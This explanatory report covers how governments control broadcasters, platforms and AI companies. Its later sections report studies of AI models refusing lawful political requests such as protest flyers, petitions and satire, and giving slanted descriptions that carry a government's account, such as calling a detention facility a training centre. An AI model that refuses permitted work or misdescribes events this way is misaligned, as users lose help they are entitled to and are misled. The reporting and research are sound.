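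On 7 July the news channel M1 went black and displayed a message that began "Public media should not lie" and apologised for having lied. Most of its senior editors lost their posts. After nearly four hours the channel came back with *The Witness*, a 1979 satire on Stalinist propaganda, but no news, according to DW's *Hungary public media reform begins with black screen apology* (2026). Orbán called the change a step in Tisza's "tyranny". CEETV's *Hungarian public news back on air after media reforms* (2026) dates the public broadcaster's first television news bulletin since the suspension to 20 August, more than six weeks later.

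In November the new board chose Attila Kert, the head of Euronews' Hungarian service, as director general. The public could watch the selection on a livestream (Pester Lloyd, *Bewerbung des Chefs im Livestream*, 2026). Kert has promised to restore the broadcaster's credibility and investigate Russian influence there, according to his former employer, Euronews (2026).

The new board is an improvement on the Media Council because no single party can outvote the other members. The three professional nominees have an important role, but accounts differ on how long they serve. Sorbán gives five years, while Daily News Hungary's *Magyar government changes public media* gives two. A five-year term would run past the next election, whereas a two-year term would come up for renewal while the present government is still in office and could pressure the organisations that nominate them.

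The way the government made the change is more worrying. It ended fixed terms by passing a law without public consultation, and a later government with two thirds of the seats could do the same to the new board. Defenders of the speed reasonably reply that Koltay's term ran to 2030, and that waiting would have left a captured regulator in charge of the reform. Poland's government had faced a similar choice over its own public broadcaster in 2023. IPI's *Hungary* (2026) accepted the fast procedure as justified for this first law and asked for full consultation on the broader one promised for the autumn. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) was warier, pointing out that new leaders and new rules do not by themselves guarantee independence, and that the broadcaster must be able to function fairly when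 those in power dislike its journalism. By November, Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) described a reform that wrote independence into law while centralising control, with up to 160 jobs to be cut. Monitors could learn more by repeating the 2025 airtime count under the new management than by reading the statute.

### NTV and the value of one television channel

Orbán built his system over years, but Vladimir Putin's government took control of Russia's main independent television channel in eleven months, mostly by using the channel's debts.

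Vladimir Gusinsky, a banker, founded NTV in 1993. By 1999 it was the only national channel outside the government's control, and it criticised the war in Chechnya and mocked politicians with puppets. On 11 May 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration, armed tax police raided the offices of Gusinsky's holding company. In June prosecutors had him arrested on a fraud charge and held for three days. In July he agreed to sell the company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas producer, and the press minister signed an annex promising to end the prosecution. Gusinsky then left the country and disowned the deal. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Gusinskiy v. Russia* that the state had used detention as a bargaining tool in a commercial negotiation.

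Gazprom, which the Russian state controlled, owned a large stake in the television channel NTV and had guaranteed loans that NTV's parent company could not repay. On 3 April 2001 Gazprom called a shareholders' meeting, replaced the board and appointed a new director. Journalists occupied the newsroom in protest, and on 14 April Gazprom's security guards took over the building. Officials described the takeover as a business dispute, which was partly true because the debts were real, but the state had chosen to collect from a channel that criticised it.

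Many of the journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6. The pension fund of the oil company Lukoil, a minority shareholder, sued to liquidate the channel's company under a rule on indebted firms, and TV-6 went off the air in January 2002. The journalists' next channel, TVS, lasted until June 2003.

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) estimated how much NTV's independent coverage affected the vote in Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999. People who disliked the government were more likely to watch NTV, so comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have isolated the effect of its coverage. The study instead compared results in otherwise similar places that could and could not receive the channel. NTV had inherited the transmitters of a Soviet educational channel, so about three quarters of Russians could receive it, and whether a town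 could do so depended largely on where Soviet planners had put a mast.

Access to NTV cut the vote for the government's party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. Unity won about 23% of the vote nationally, so these are very large effects. In survey data, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition, even after controlling for how they had intended to vote a month earlier.

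The estimate is probably near the upper limit of one outlet's effect on an election. Unity was about three months old, so voters had few settled opinions about it. NTV also took sides, and the state channels campaigned just as hard for Unity, so the figure measures the effect of opposing coverage more than that of neutral reporting. Still, it gives a rough idea of *r*, the politician's gain from silence in Besley and Prat's model. A government that could lose nine points because of one channel can justify paying a great deal for it, or seizing it despite some bad press abroad.

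### VKontakte's founder

A government can control a newsroom by controlling a few hundred people, but users wrote everything on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. To control it, Russian officials needed someone at the top who would delete groups and hand over data when they asked.

After Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011, the security service, the FSB, asked the social network VKontakte to close groups that were organising protests. Pavel Durov, who had founded the network in 2006, refused and published the request with a picture of a dog in a hoodie sticking out its tongue. In April 2013 investigators searched the company's offices over a traffic accident they linked to Durov, and in the same month two other founders sold their combined 48% stake in the company to a Russian investment fund, UCP. By Durov's account, the FSB then demanded the personal data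 of people who ran groups supporting the Ukrainian protests of 2013, and prosecutors demanded the closure of a group run by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

Durov sold a 12% stake in January 2014. In April the company dismissed him as chief executive, saying that his resignation letter from March still stood, although he had publicly withdrawn it. Durov left Russia and said the network was now in the hands of two businessmen close to the Kremlin. UCP denied acting for the government, and it was also fighting Durov in court over his new messaging service, Telegram, so it certainly had commercial motives. The political explanation became more convincing in 2021, when control passed to an insurer with state ties and to Gazprom-Media, the company that had taken NTV, and the son of a senior Kremlin official became chief executive.

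### One per cent of a Chinese company

Since about 2020, the Chinese state has bought shares in some platforms, although Chinese law already lets officials order any platform to delete a post. Entities with ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. In 2021, such entities also took 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. Both stakes came with the right to appoint a director. An official from the regulator took one of the three board seats at the ByteDance subsidiary.

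The Chinese government's small stakes in platform companies are called "golden shares" because they carry rights far beyond their size, including a seat on the board. The ByteDance stake reportedly cost about $300,000. A government director learns of a new product or a change in ranking before the public does and can object while it is still a plan, whereas a censor's order comes after publication. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that the director at ByteDance also had a say in who ran content control. ByteDance says the stake covers only its Chinese services and does not affect TikTok abroad. Outsiders cannot check how much the directors have changed, and their separate effect may be small because the government has so many other means of control. But a government could easily copy the arrangement in a country where open censorship is illegal.

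### Turkey's slow lane

Turkey's government could put pressure on American platforms because it controlled the cables that connected them to Turkish users, even though it owned no shares in the companies and could not dismiss their managers. In July 2020 parliament required every social network with more than a million daily users in Turkey to appoint a local representative, keep Turkish users' data in the country, and answer individual complaints within 48 hours. A company that did not appoint a representative faced escalating penalties: a fine of 10 million lira, another of 30 million, a ban on selling advertising to Turkish companies, and then court orders that would cut its bandwidth in Turkey by half and finally by as much as 90%.

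Slowing a platform to a tenth of its normal speed makes it almost useless, particularly for video, but the government can truthfully say that it has not banned anything. The threat was enough to make YouTube agree in December 2020, and TikTok and Facebook in January 2021. Twitter was still refusing when the advertising ban took effect that month, but it agreed two months later, before any court had slowed it.

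Many democracies require platforms to have a local representative so that citizens have somebody to sue. In Turkey, where people have gone to prison for insulting the president, this requirement also gave prosecutors a person and an office in the country to target. On the eve of the presidential election of May 2023, Twitter restricted some posts for users in Turkey. Elon Musk, its owner, defended this by saying the alternative was for Turkey to slow down the whole service. The threat was believable because the authorities had restricted Twitter for about half a day after the earthquakes that February.

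### Why platforms remove too much

The Turkish law also made a platform liable for damages if it failed to remove, within 24 hours, content that a court had found unlawful. Many countries have similar rules, some of which apply before any court has ruled. They usually do not penalize platforms for removing lawful posts by mistake, so platforms have a reason to delete far more than the law forbids.

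Suppose someone complains about a post that accuses a mayor of taking bribes. The platform's lawyers think there is a 5% chance that the post is unlawful, in which case leaving it up will cost the platform €1,000. The expected cost of leaving it up is therefore €50, while removing it costs perhaps one cent in advertising revenue. So the platform removes the post, though it is 95% likely to be lawful. In general, the platform removes a post whenever the probability that it is unlawful exceeds *b*/*L*, where *b* is what the post earns and *L* is the penalty. In this example, the threshold is one in 100,000.

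In practice the platform would not ask its lawyers, because an hour of their time costs more than the post will ever earn. Anyone can therefore get a post removed by complaining, and politicians have more reason to complain than most people and more staff to do it.

Now suppose the platform also owes the author €1,000 if it removes a lawful post. Removing the post then has an expected cost of €950 (95% of €1,000), against €50 for leaving it up, so the platform leaves it up. With equal penalties on both sides, the platform removes only posts that are more likely than not to be unlawful. Few legislatures have gone this far. The European Union's Digital Services Act is milder, requiring platforms to give reasons for a removal and let the author appeal. American law mostly shields platforms from lawsuits both for removing a user's post and for leaving it up.

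Experiments support this reasoning, although the best-known one is small and old. In *The Multatuli Project* (2004), Sjoera Nas of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text from 1871, whose author died in 1887, on websites at ten internet providers. She then complained, in the name of an invented society, that the text infringed copyright, and seven of the ten providers removed it. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of real copyright complaints, most of them automated, and found that more than a quarter raised clear doubts about their validity. Both studies concern copyright complaints rather than political ones, and large platforms have some reason to keep posts up, since users who lose too many will leave. That pressure is weakest for a post few people have seen, such as a local reporter's first story about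 the mayor.

### The sale of TikTok

The United States government forced a change of ownership at TikTok, which had about 170 million American users. An April 2024 law gave its owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. If ByteDance didn't sell, app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving the platform.

The government made two security arguments for the law. First, Chinese law can compel ByteDance to hand over data, and TikTok held the locations, contacts and viewing habits of half the country, which could help a foreign intelligence service find people to blackmail or recruit. Second, China could use the recommendation system to quietly promote or bury videos on subjects such as Taiwan, though the government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had done this to American users. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously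 upheld the law, relying on the data argument, which does not depend on the content of any video.

The risk of manipulation on TikTok was still serious because, as with golden shares, an owner who answers to a government can change a ranking without anyone outside noticing. But the remedy gave another government partial control over the choice of the next owner, since the law let the president decide whether a sale was good enough. President Trump also put off enforcing the law five times during 2025, although it allowed only one 90-day extension. Companies that kept serving TikTok in the meantime risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, with only the administration's assurance that it would not collect them.

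The sale of TikTok's American business closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, took 15% each, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Oracle oversees the data and the retraining of the recommendation system. Its co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump, and Ellison's son runs the company that owns CBS. Critics feared that the government had moved TikTok from a foreign rival's influence to that of its own friends. Within days, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor announced an inquiry.

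A power failure can produce such complaints, and rich investors in American technology with no ties to any president are hard to find. Capture, by definition, requires control, and nobody has shown that the administration can get the new owners to make decisions they would not otherwise make. Szeidl and Szucs could detect an exchange in Hungary only because they had data on both sides of it, which suggests watching what the new owners receive from the government.

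### The levers compared

Governments subject to strong courts also use some of these levers. In 2025 the US Congress withdrew federal money from public broadcasting, and the Trump administration began to dismantle the international broadcaster Voice of America. American judges have also repeatedly had to decide when an official's request to a platform amounts to a threat. Threats and requests made outside any legal procedure are called informal pressure, or "jawboning" in the United States. They work best when the official making them could also use one of the other levers.

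| Lever | How governments used it | Cases | What the government needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Filled regulators and broadcasters with loyal people, often for long terms | Hungary's Media Council and MTVA | Enough votes in parliament to do without the opposition |
| Funding | Gave advertising or budgets to friendly outlets and withheld them from critics | Hungarian state advertising | Freedom to spend without published criteria |
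| Ownership | Had allies or state companies buy the provider, called in its debts, or took a small stake with a board seat | KESMA, NTV, VKontakte, ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary | Friendly buyers, and an owner who was in debt, afraid or willing |
| Licences | Refused or awarded frequencies, and blocked or exempted mergers | Klubrádió, Axel Springer and Ringier, KESMA | A regulator it controlled, or a power to overrule one |
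| Market access | Threatened to slow, ban or force the sale of a service | Turkey's 2020 law, TikTok | A market the company did not want to lose |
| Informal pressure | Phoned editors, demanded deletions and data, hinted at prosecution | Hungarian ministry press officers, the FSB and VKontakte | Another lever in reserve, and usually secrecy |

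## How political control shows up in AI answers

A government that controls its country's newspapers also controls much of the text an AI developer can collect in that country's language. It can therefore influence assistants without contacting an AI company. Researchers have looked for political influence in models' training text, in the requests models refuse, and in how models describe disputed events. They have had much more difficulty identifying the cause of a slant than detecting one.

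### State media in the training text

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), provides the most thorough evidence, in six linked studies. Five of them concern China, where the central government writes some articles and directs newspapers to print them. The researchers combined 530,694 of these articles with 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas and carries officially approved news.

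They compared the articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set built from web pages. A document counted as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with an article that one was probably copied from the other, or both from a third text. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copies.

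OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave commercial models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The phrases were probably in the training data, but a model can reproduce a slogan without giving slanted answers.

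To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, which had learned from very little Chinese. They trained copies further on scripted articles, other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or general Chinese web pages. Then they asked each copy 144 questions about China, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the government. If the extra training had made no difference, the copy's answer would have been more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had smaller effects. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

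This study provides the strongest evidence of causation of the six, because the copies of the model differed only in the text the researchers added. It probably overstates the size of the effect, because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most, and a commercial developer would mix state articles in with the other training data.

A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide which language each was written in, and had nine people compare them. For questions about China, the raters chose the answer first written in Chinese as the more favourable one 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, about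 what guessing would produce. When an AI judged the answers instead, the larger GPT-4o showed a wider gap than GPT-3.5. Questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese websites gave similar results.

The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the freest countries, they were about the same or slightly less favourable. This is some evidence against the objection that people who write in Chinese may simply be fonder of China, whatever their government does. Patriotism would explain the pattern only if it were stronger where the press is less free. The result is still a correlation and could have other causes. For instance, if citizens praise the government online because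 they fear arrest, models will learn from that praise even if their training data contains no state media.

Most of these audits used models that companies have since replaced, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies on newer ones for a companion website. Every newer model still gave answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a strong correlation of −0.89. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases from memory, as one would expect of larger models.

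Waight and colleagues believe that this influence has so far been unintended. It isn't capture unless the government controls later answers. But a government that learns of the effect has a reason to publish more material and keep it free to read.

State media can make up a much larger share of training data in other languages than in English. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from two public training sets. State media supplied about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. These figures include independent public service broadcasters, which supplied all of the state media pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, where the share was 7.7%. In Uyghur and Belarusian, government-controlled outlets supplied nearly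 three fifths of the state media pages.

The true shares may be higher. For Chinese, Li and colleagues estimate 0.2%, far below the 1.64% in CulturaX that matched state articles. The two studies used different training sets and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for copied wording wherever it appeared.

Among the dataset's English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise since late 2024 to publishers blocking the software that AI developers use to collect pages. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. A public service broadcaster may have good reasons to withhold its journalism from AI companies, but doing so increases the proportion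 of state propaganda in AI training data.

State media can also reach an assistant through web search. Li and colleagues had four models from 2024 read state media articles, then asked them, in the languages of the countries involved, which country various disputed territories belong to. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, answers shifted towards that country's claim. The shift was largest with articles in English, which many governments publish for foreign readers. When the articles came from all the claimants, the answers were more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy. The researchers controlled what the models read, so the articles must have caused these changes. An ordinary web search would seldom return only one government's outlets, except perhaps in a language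 in which that government publishes much of the available material.

### Requests that models refuse

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models protect some governments from criticism. The board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 its researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about the authorities in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five, Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models declined 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones.

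The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them. Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited the Thai law against insulting the monarchy. But a model's explanation of its refusal is poor evidence of the real cause. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, sometimes responding that it would not write one about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

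The averages conceal large differences between models, as the results for eight of them show.

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
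| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Google made both a model with no gap and a model with a gap of 29 points, so the developer's home country and general policies cannot fully explain the results. Local law cannot fully explain them either, since Taiwan protects political speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything connected with the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive.

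Models may also refuse some requests to protect the user. A person who hands out flyers against the Saudi government in Riyadh could go to prison, and the model has no information showing that the request came from Australia. Responses to the board's opinion questions offer some support for this explanation. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. The Oversight Board does not claim to know the cause, and its study could not have identified one because each group had only five places, which differ in wealth, language and much else.

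For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 political requests on subjects such as pensions and election rules, all concerning lawful, peaceful activity. They wrote each request in three versions, one naming two Chinese cities, one naming two cities in a democracy, and one naming two invented towns. Only the cities and the name of the government differed between versions.

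Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented towns. Kimi, one of the four, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in Canada but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in China.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only to research and write about an opinion. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the requests to organise people and 32.6% of the others. They refused more of the requests to organise people in support of the government (53.7%) than of the requests to criticise it without organising anyone (41.7%). For non-political activities, such as community events, organising raised the refusal rate by only eight percentage points. Similarly, earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors left much criticism online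 but removed posts that could bring people together.

The models are less selective than those censors, since they refused two fifths of the requests for criticism that involved no organising. Yet when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four models correctly labelled 95.2% of these as criticism without organising. Developers may refuse too much for the same reason that platforms remove too much, because they are penalised only for what they let through. Liu and colleagues could not separate this explanation from two others: safety training that makes models likely to refuse anything sensitive, and training text that already contains the state's views.

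Because the three versions were otherwise identical, the place named must have caused the difference in refusals. The experiment cannot show how the models came to treat China differently. Chinese law, which requires AI services to restrict content that threatens the state, can't be the whole explanation, because four American models, which are not available in China, refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the rest.

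Comparing the two groups of developers directly produced much weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models are stricter than American ones about political requests in particular, compared with other harmful requests. They found a difference of 18.4 percentage points in that direction. But about a quarter of the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini. With so few models, a claim that "Chinese AI" refuses more than "American AI" depends heavily on the choice of models.

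The language of the question mattered too. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models' extra refusals for requests about China fell from 62 points to about 20. But evasive answers, which recommended official channels or added so many qualifications that they gave no real help, rose from 2% to 23% of the total. An auditor who counted only refusals would have greatly overestimated how freely the models answered in Chinese.

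### Answers that carry the government's account

Users notice when an assistant refuses to answer, but they get no warning when a fluent answer repeats the government's version of events. In the Oversight Board's test, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 requests for an opinion on China's leaders and institutions, and every opinion was favourable.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for signs of political control in answers from nine open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven from China and two from elsewhere. The researchers collected 200 images on subjects including Tibet, Taiwan and the Hong Kong protests of 2019, and listed the facts that a faithful description of each should contain. Two AI judges then checked 21,708 answers for refusals and, separately, for wording that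 advanced the Chinese government's account. One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but fewer than 5% of the answers with the government's framing.

Over four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers with this framing rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and then 2.0%, before rising to 4.6% in the newest model. Someone who measured only refusals would have thought the later models were more open.

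Yang and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training were responsible, but they observed the models without altering them, and several other things also changed. The newest model has a different architecture. Typical answers became about four times as long, which leaves more room for a slanted phrase. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and places in the pictures, which is necessary for repeating the official story about them. With four generations, a steady trend in either direction would also appear by chance one time in twelve.

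Judging whether an answer favours a government is also harder than spotting a refusal. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers and agreed almost perfectly about refusals, but their agreement on framing was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. The main AI judge missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts considered slanted, though it was usually right about those it flagged. The reported rates of slanted answers are therefore imprecise and probably too low.

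The Chinese models used the government's framing in 12.9% of their answers, compared with 4.0% for the two models from elsewhere. The difference was much smaller in the second AI judge's ratings, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The effect of language was more reliable. The framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English prompts, and the rate was higher in Chinese for all nine models. The framing was also far more common when the researchers named a subject in words (36.5%) than when they showed a picture of it (9.8%). Both results suggest that much of the slant comes from text the models have learned, as Waight and colleagues would predict, but they can't show whether the models learned it from web pages or in post-training.

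### Safety training as a tool for censors

Ball and Hackemann argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally improving the tools of censorship. The post-training that teaches a model to refuse instructions for building a bomb can also teach it to refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because criminals look for ways around refusals, researchers keep making refusals more precise and harder to evade, and a government can use each improvement to suppress political information. China's internet regulator reportedly already has developers prepare thousands of questions that a model must decline, about half of them political.

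Ball and Hackemann do not oppose safety research. They point out that criminals and terrorists could use models more easily without safeguards, and they cite reports of people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. They want researchers to take deliberate misuse seriously and to develop tests that can reveal political censorship without the developer's help.

Some libertarians would go further and stop the work altogether. They argue that adults can write an extremist pamphlet in Microsoft Word and nobody expects Microsoft to check it. This comparison is weak, because Word doesn't supply the content. They also see the tricks that get past a model's refusals as insurance, like the private networks people use to get around internet censorship. This argument is stronger, but the tricks help only people who already suspect that an answer is missing or slanted.

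Others think the danger is exaggerated, because a government that wants to censor AI can ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban is obvious and deprives the country of a useful technology. A retrained assistant can still help with homework and code while avoiding the subject of the government's failures. Critics also point to constitutions and independent courts. Ball and Hackemann accept that these protect people in liberal democracies, as long as the state is willing and able to enforce the law, even against foreign companies.

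Chinese state media appear to have influenced Western models through training text, without any censor using safety methods, and a developer could use post-training to correct the slant. Waight and colleagues expect that companies could train away the difference between answers in Chinese and English. But they warn that this might remove only the visible symptom, and researchers would lose their main way of detecting the influence.

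Safety training could also produce political censorship by accident, if training a model to avoid violence also makes it cautious about protest. The Oversight Board's researchers also asked the models to justify violence against leaders or to endorse it in a limerick. Most models refused more than 90% of these requests. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, the two that never refused to write ordinary criticism, refused only 73% and 72%, so caution about violence may spread to politics in some models. But GPT-5.2 refused more than 97% of the violent requests and still treated criticism of restrictive and permissive governments almost identically. Developers can evidently make a model strict about violence without giving extra protection to governments that punish their critics.

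## The levers governments hold over AI companies

Chinese law is at least part of the reason Chinese models refuse so many requests about Chinese politics. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or harms the country's image. An earlier draft also required everything a model wrote to be true and accurate, which no language model could have achieved. The final version requires only that services take effective measures to improve accuracy.

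### Content rules in China, Turkey and India

A Chinese company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. This rule covers any general-purpose assistant. In practice, officials also test the model themselves. More than 700 services had registered by the end of 2025.

A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to check each source of training text and drop any in which more than 5% of the material is unlawful or harmful. They must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. They must also keep a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second list includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.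 When a tester draws 300 questions from each list, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 from the second.

To pass, a model therefore has to give acceptable answers to questions about the political system and cannot refuse everything political. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found fewer refusals and more of the government's framing in later Qwen models. But they did not test that explanation, and the rules apply to services offered in China, not to parameters that a company publishes for anyone to download. After launch, companies have more reason to make their assistants refuse, because a company that finds its assistant producing forbidden content must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

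China's rules are closer to open censorship than to capture, because the government published them, so Chinese users can find out about them. But someone abroad who uses a product built on a Chinese open-weight model may not know where the model came from.

Turkey has applied older laws to AI. In July 2025 Grok, which replies to users publicly on the social network X, insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in several posts. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court blocked access to about 50 posts. The court could block individual posts because each had its own web address. Answers in a private chat don't, so a Turkish court that objected to such an answer would have to block the whole assistant or order the company to change it.

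India's government tried to introduce a permit system. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way. A junior technology minister said the answer broke Indian law. A week later the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the permission requirement within two weeks, after the industry protested.

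In between, Google announced that Gemini would not answer many questions about India's coming election. Google may have done this even without the threat, since it had said the previous December that it would restrict election answers worldwide. India's binding rules came later and mostly concern other material. Since February 2026 companies have had to label realistic AI-made pictures, audio and video, and platforms have had three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after an official or court order.

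### Federal contracts in the United States

No US federal law prescribes how AI companies' assistants should answer political questions, but the government has used its purchases to influence those answers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions, called the Unbiased AI Principles, for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

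The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo by the office's director (Vought, 2025), restates both principles without the words "such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must request basic documents about each model and may also request system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of political bias tests. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

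The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, turned these principles into a detailed contract clause. A model's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The supplier must test for bias, often with pairs of questions that differ only in a detail such as the party they name. It is unclear who writes the tests, which the clause describes as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined". If the government finds systematic bias, the supplier must fix it at no charge, which may mean adjusting the model itself. A supplier that fails can lose payment, have functions suspended and receive a poor rating that counts against it in later bids.

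The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, published two drafts for comment before issuing its own clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the final version had mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles", which several companies and other commenters had objected to, and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models factual, accurate and objective. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, although officers could use it earlier, and GSA still plans a formal regulation.

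The final clause relaxed the supplier's duties without reducing the government's powers. GSA can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets it suspend a model "at any time".

This change could make informal pressure easier. A supplier accused of breaking a written ban on partisan judgments can argue that the model's answers were not partisan, but it has less to argue about if the government can suspend the model without stating a reason. But commercial customers often keep the right to stop using a product, and a benefits office might need to switch off a faulty model within minutes.

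The Pentagon went back to the older wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that requires compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles but lets each part of the department adapt the contract language to the risk involved. A company that sells the same model to three departments may therefore have to meet three different descriptions of neutrality.

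| Document | Date | What it requires of a model's answers | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | July 2025 | Truth-seeking and neutrality, with no "dogmas such as DEI" | End the contract |
| Vought's memo | December 2025 | The same principles, without the mention of DEI | End the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation |
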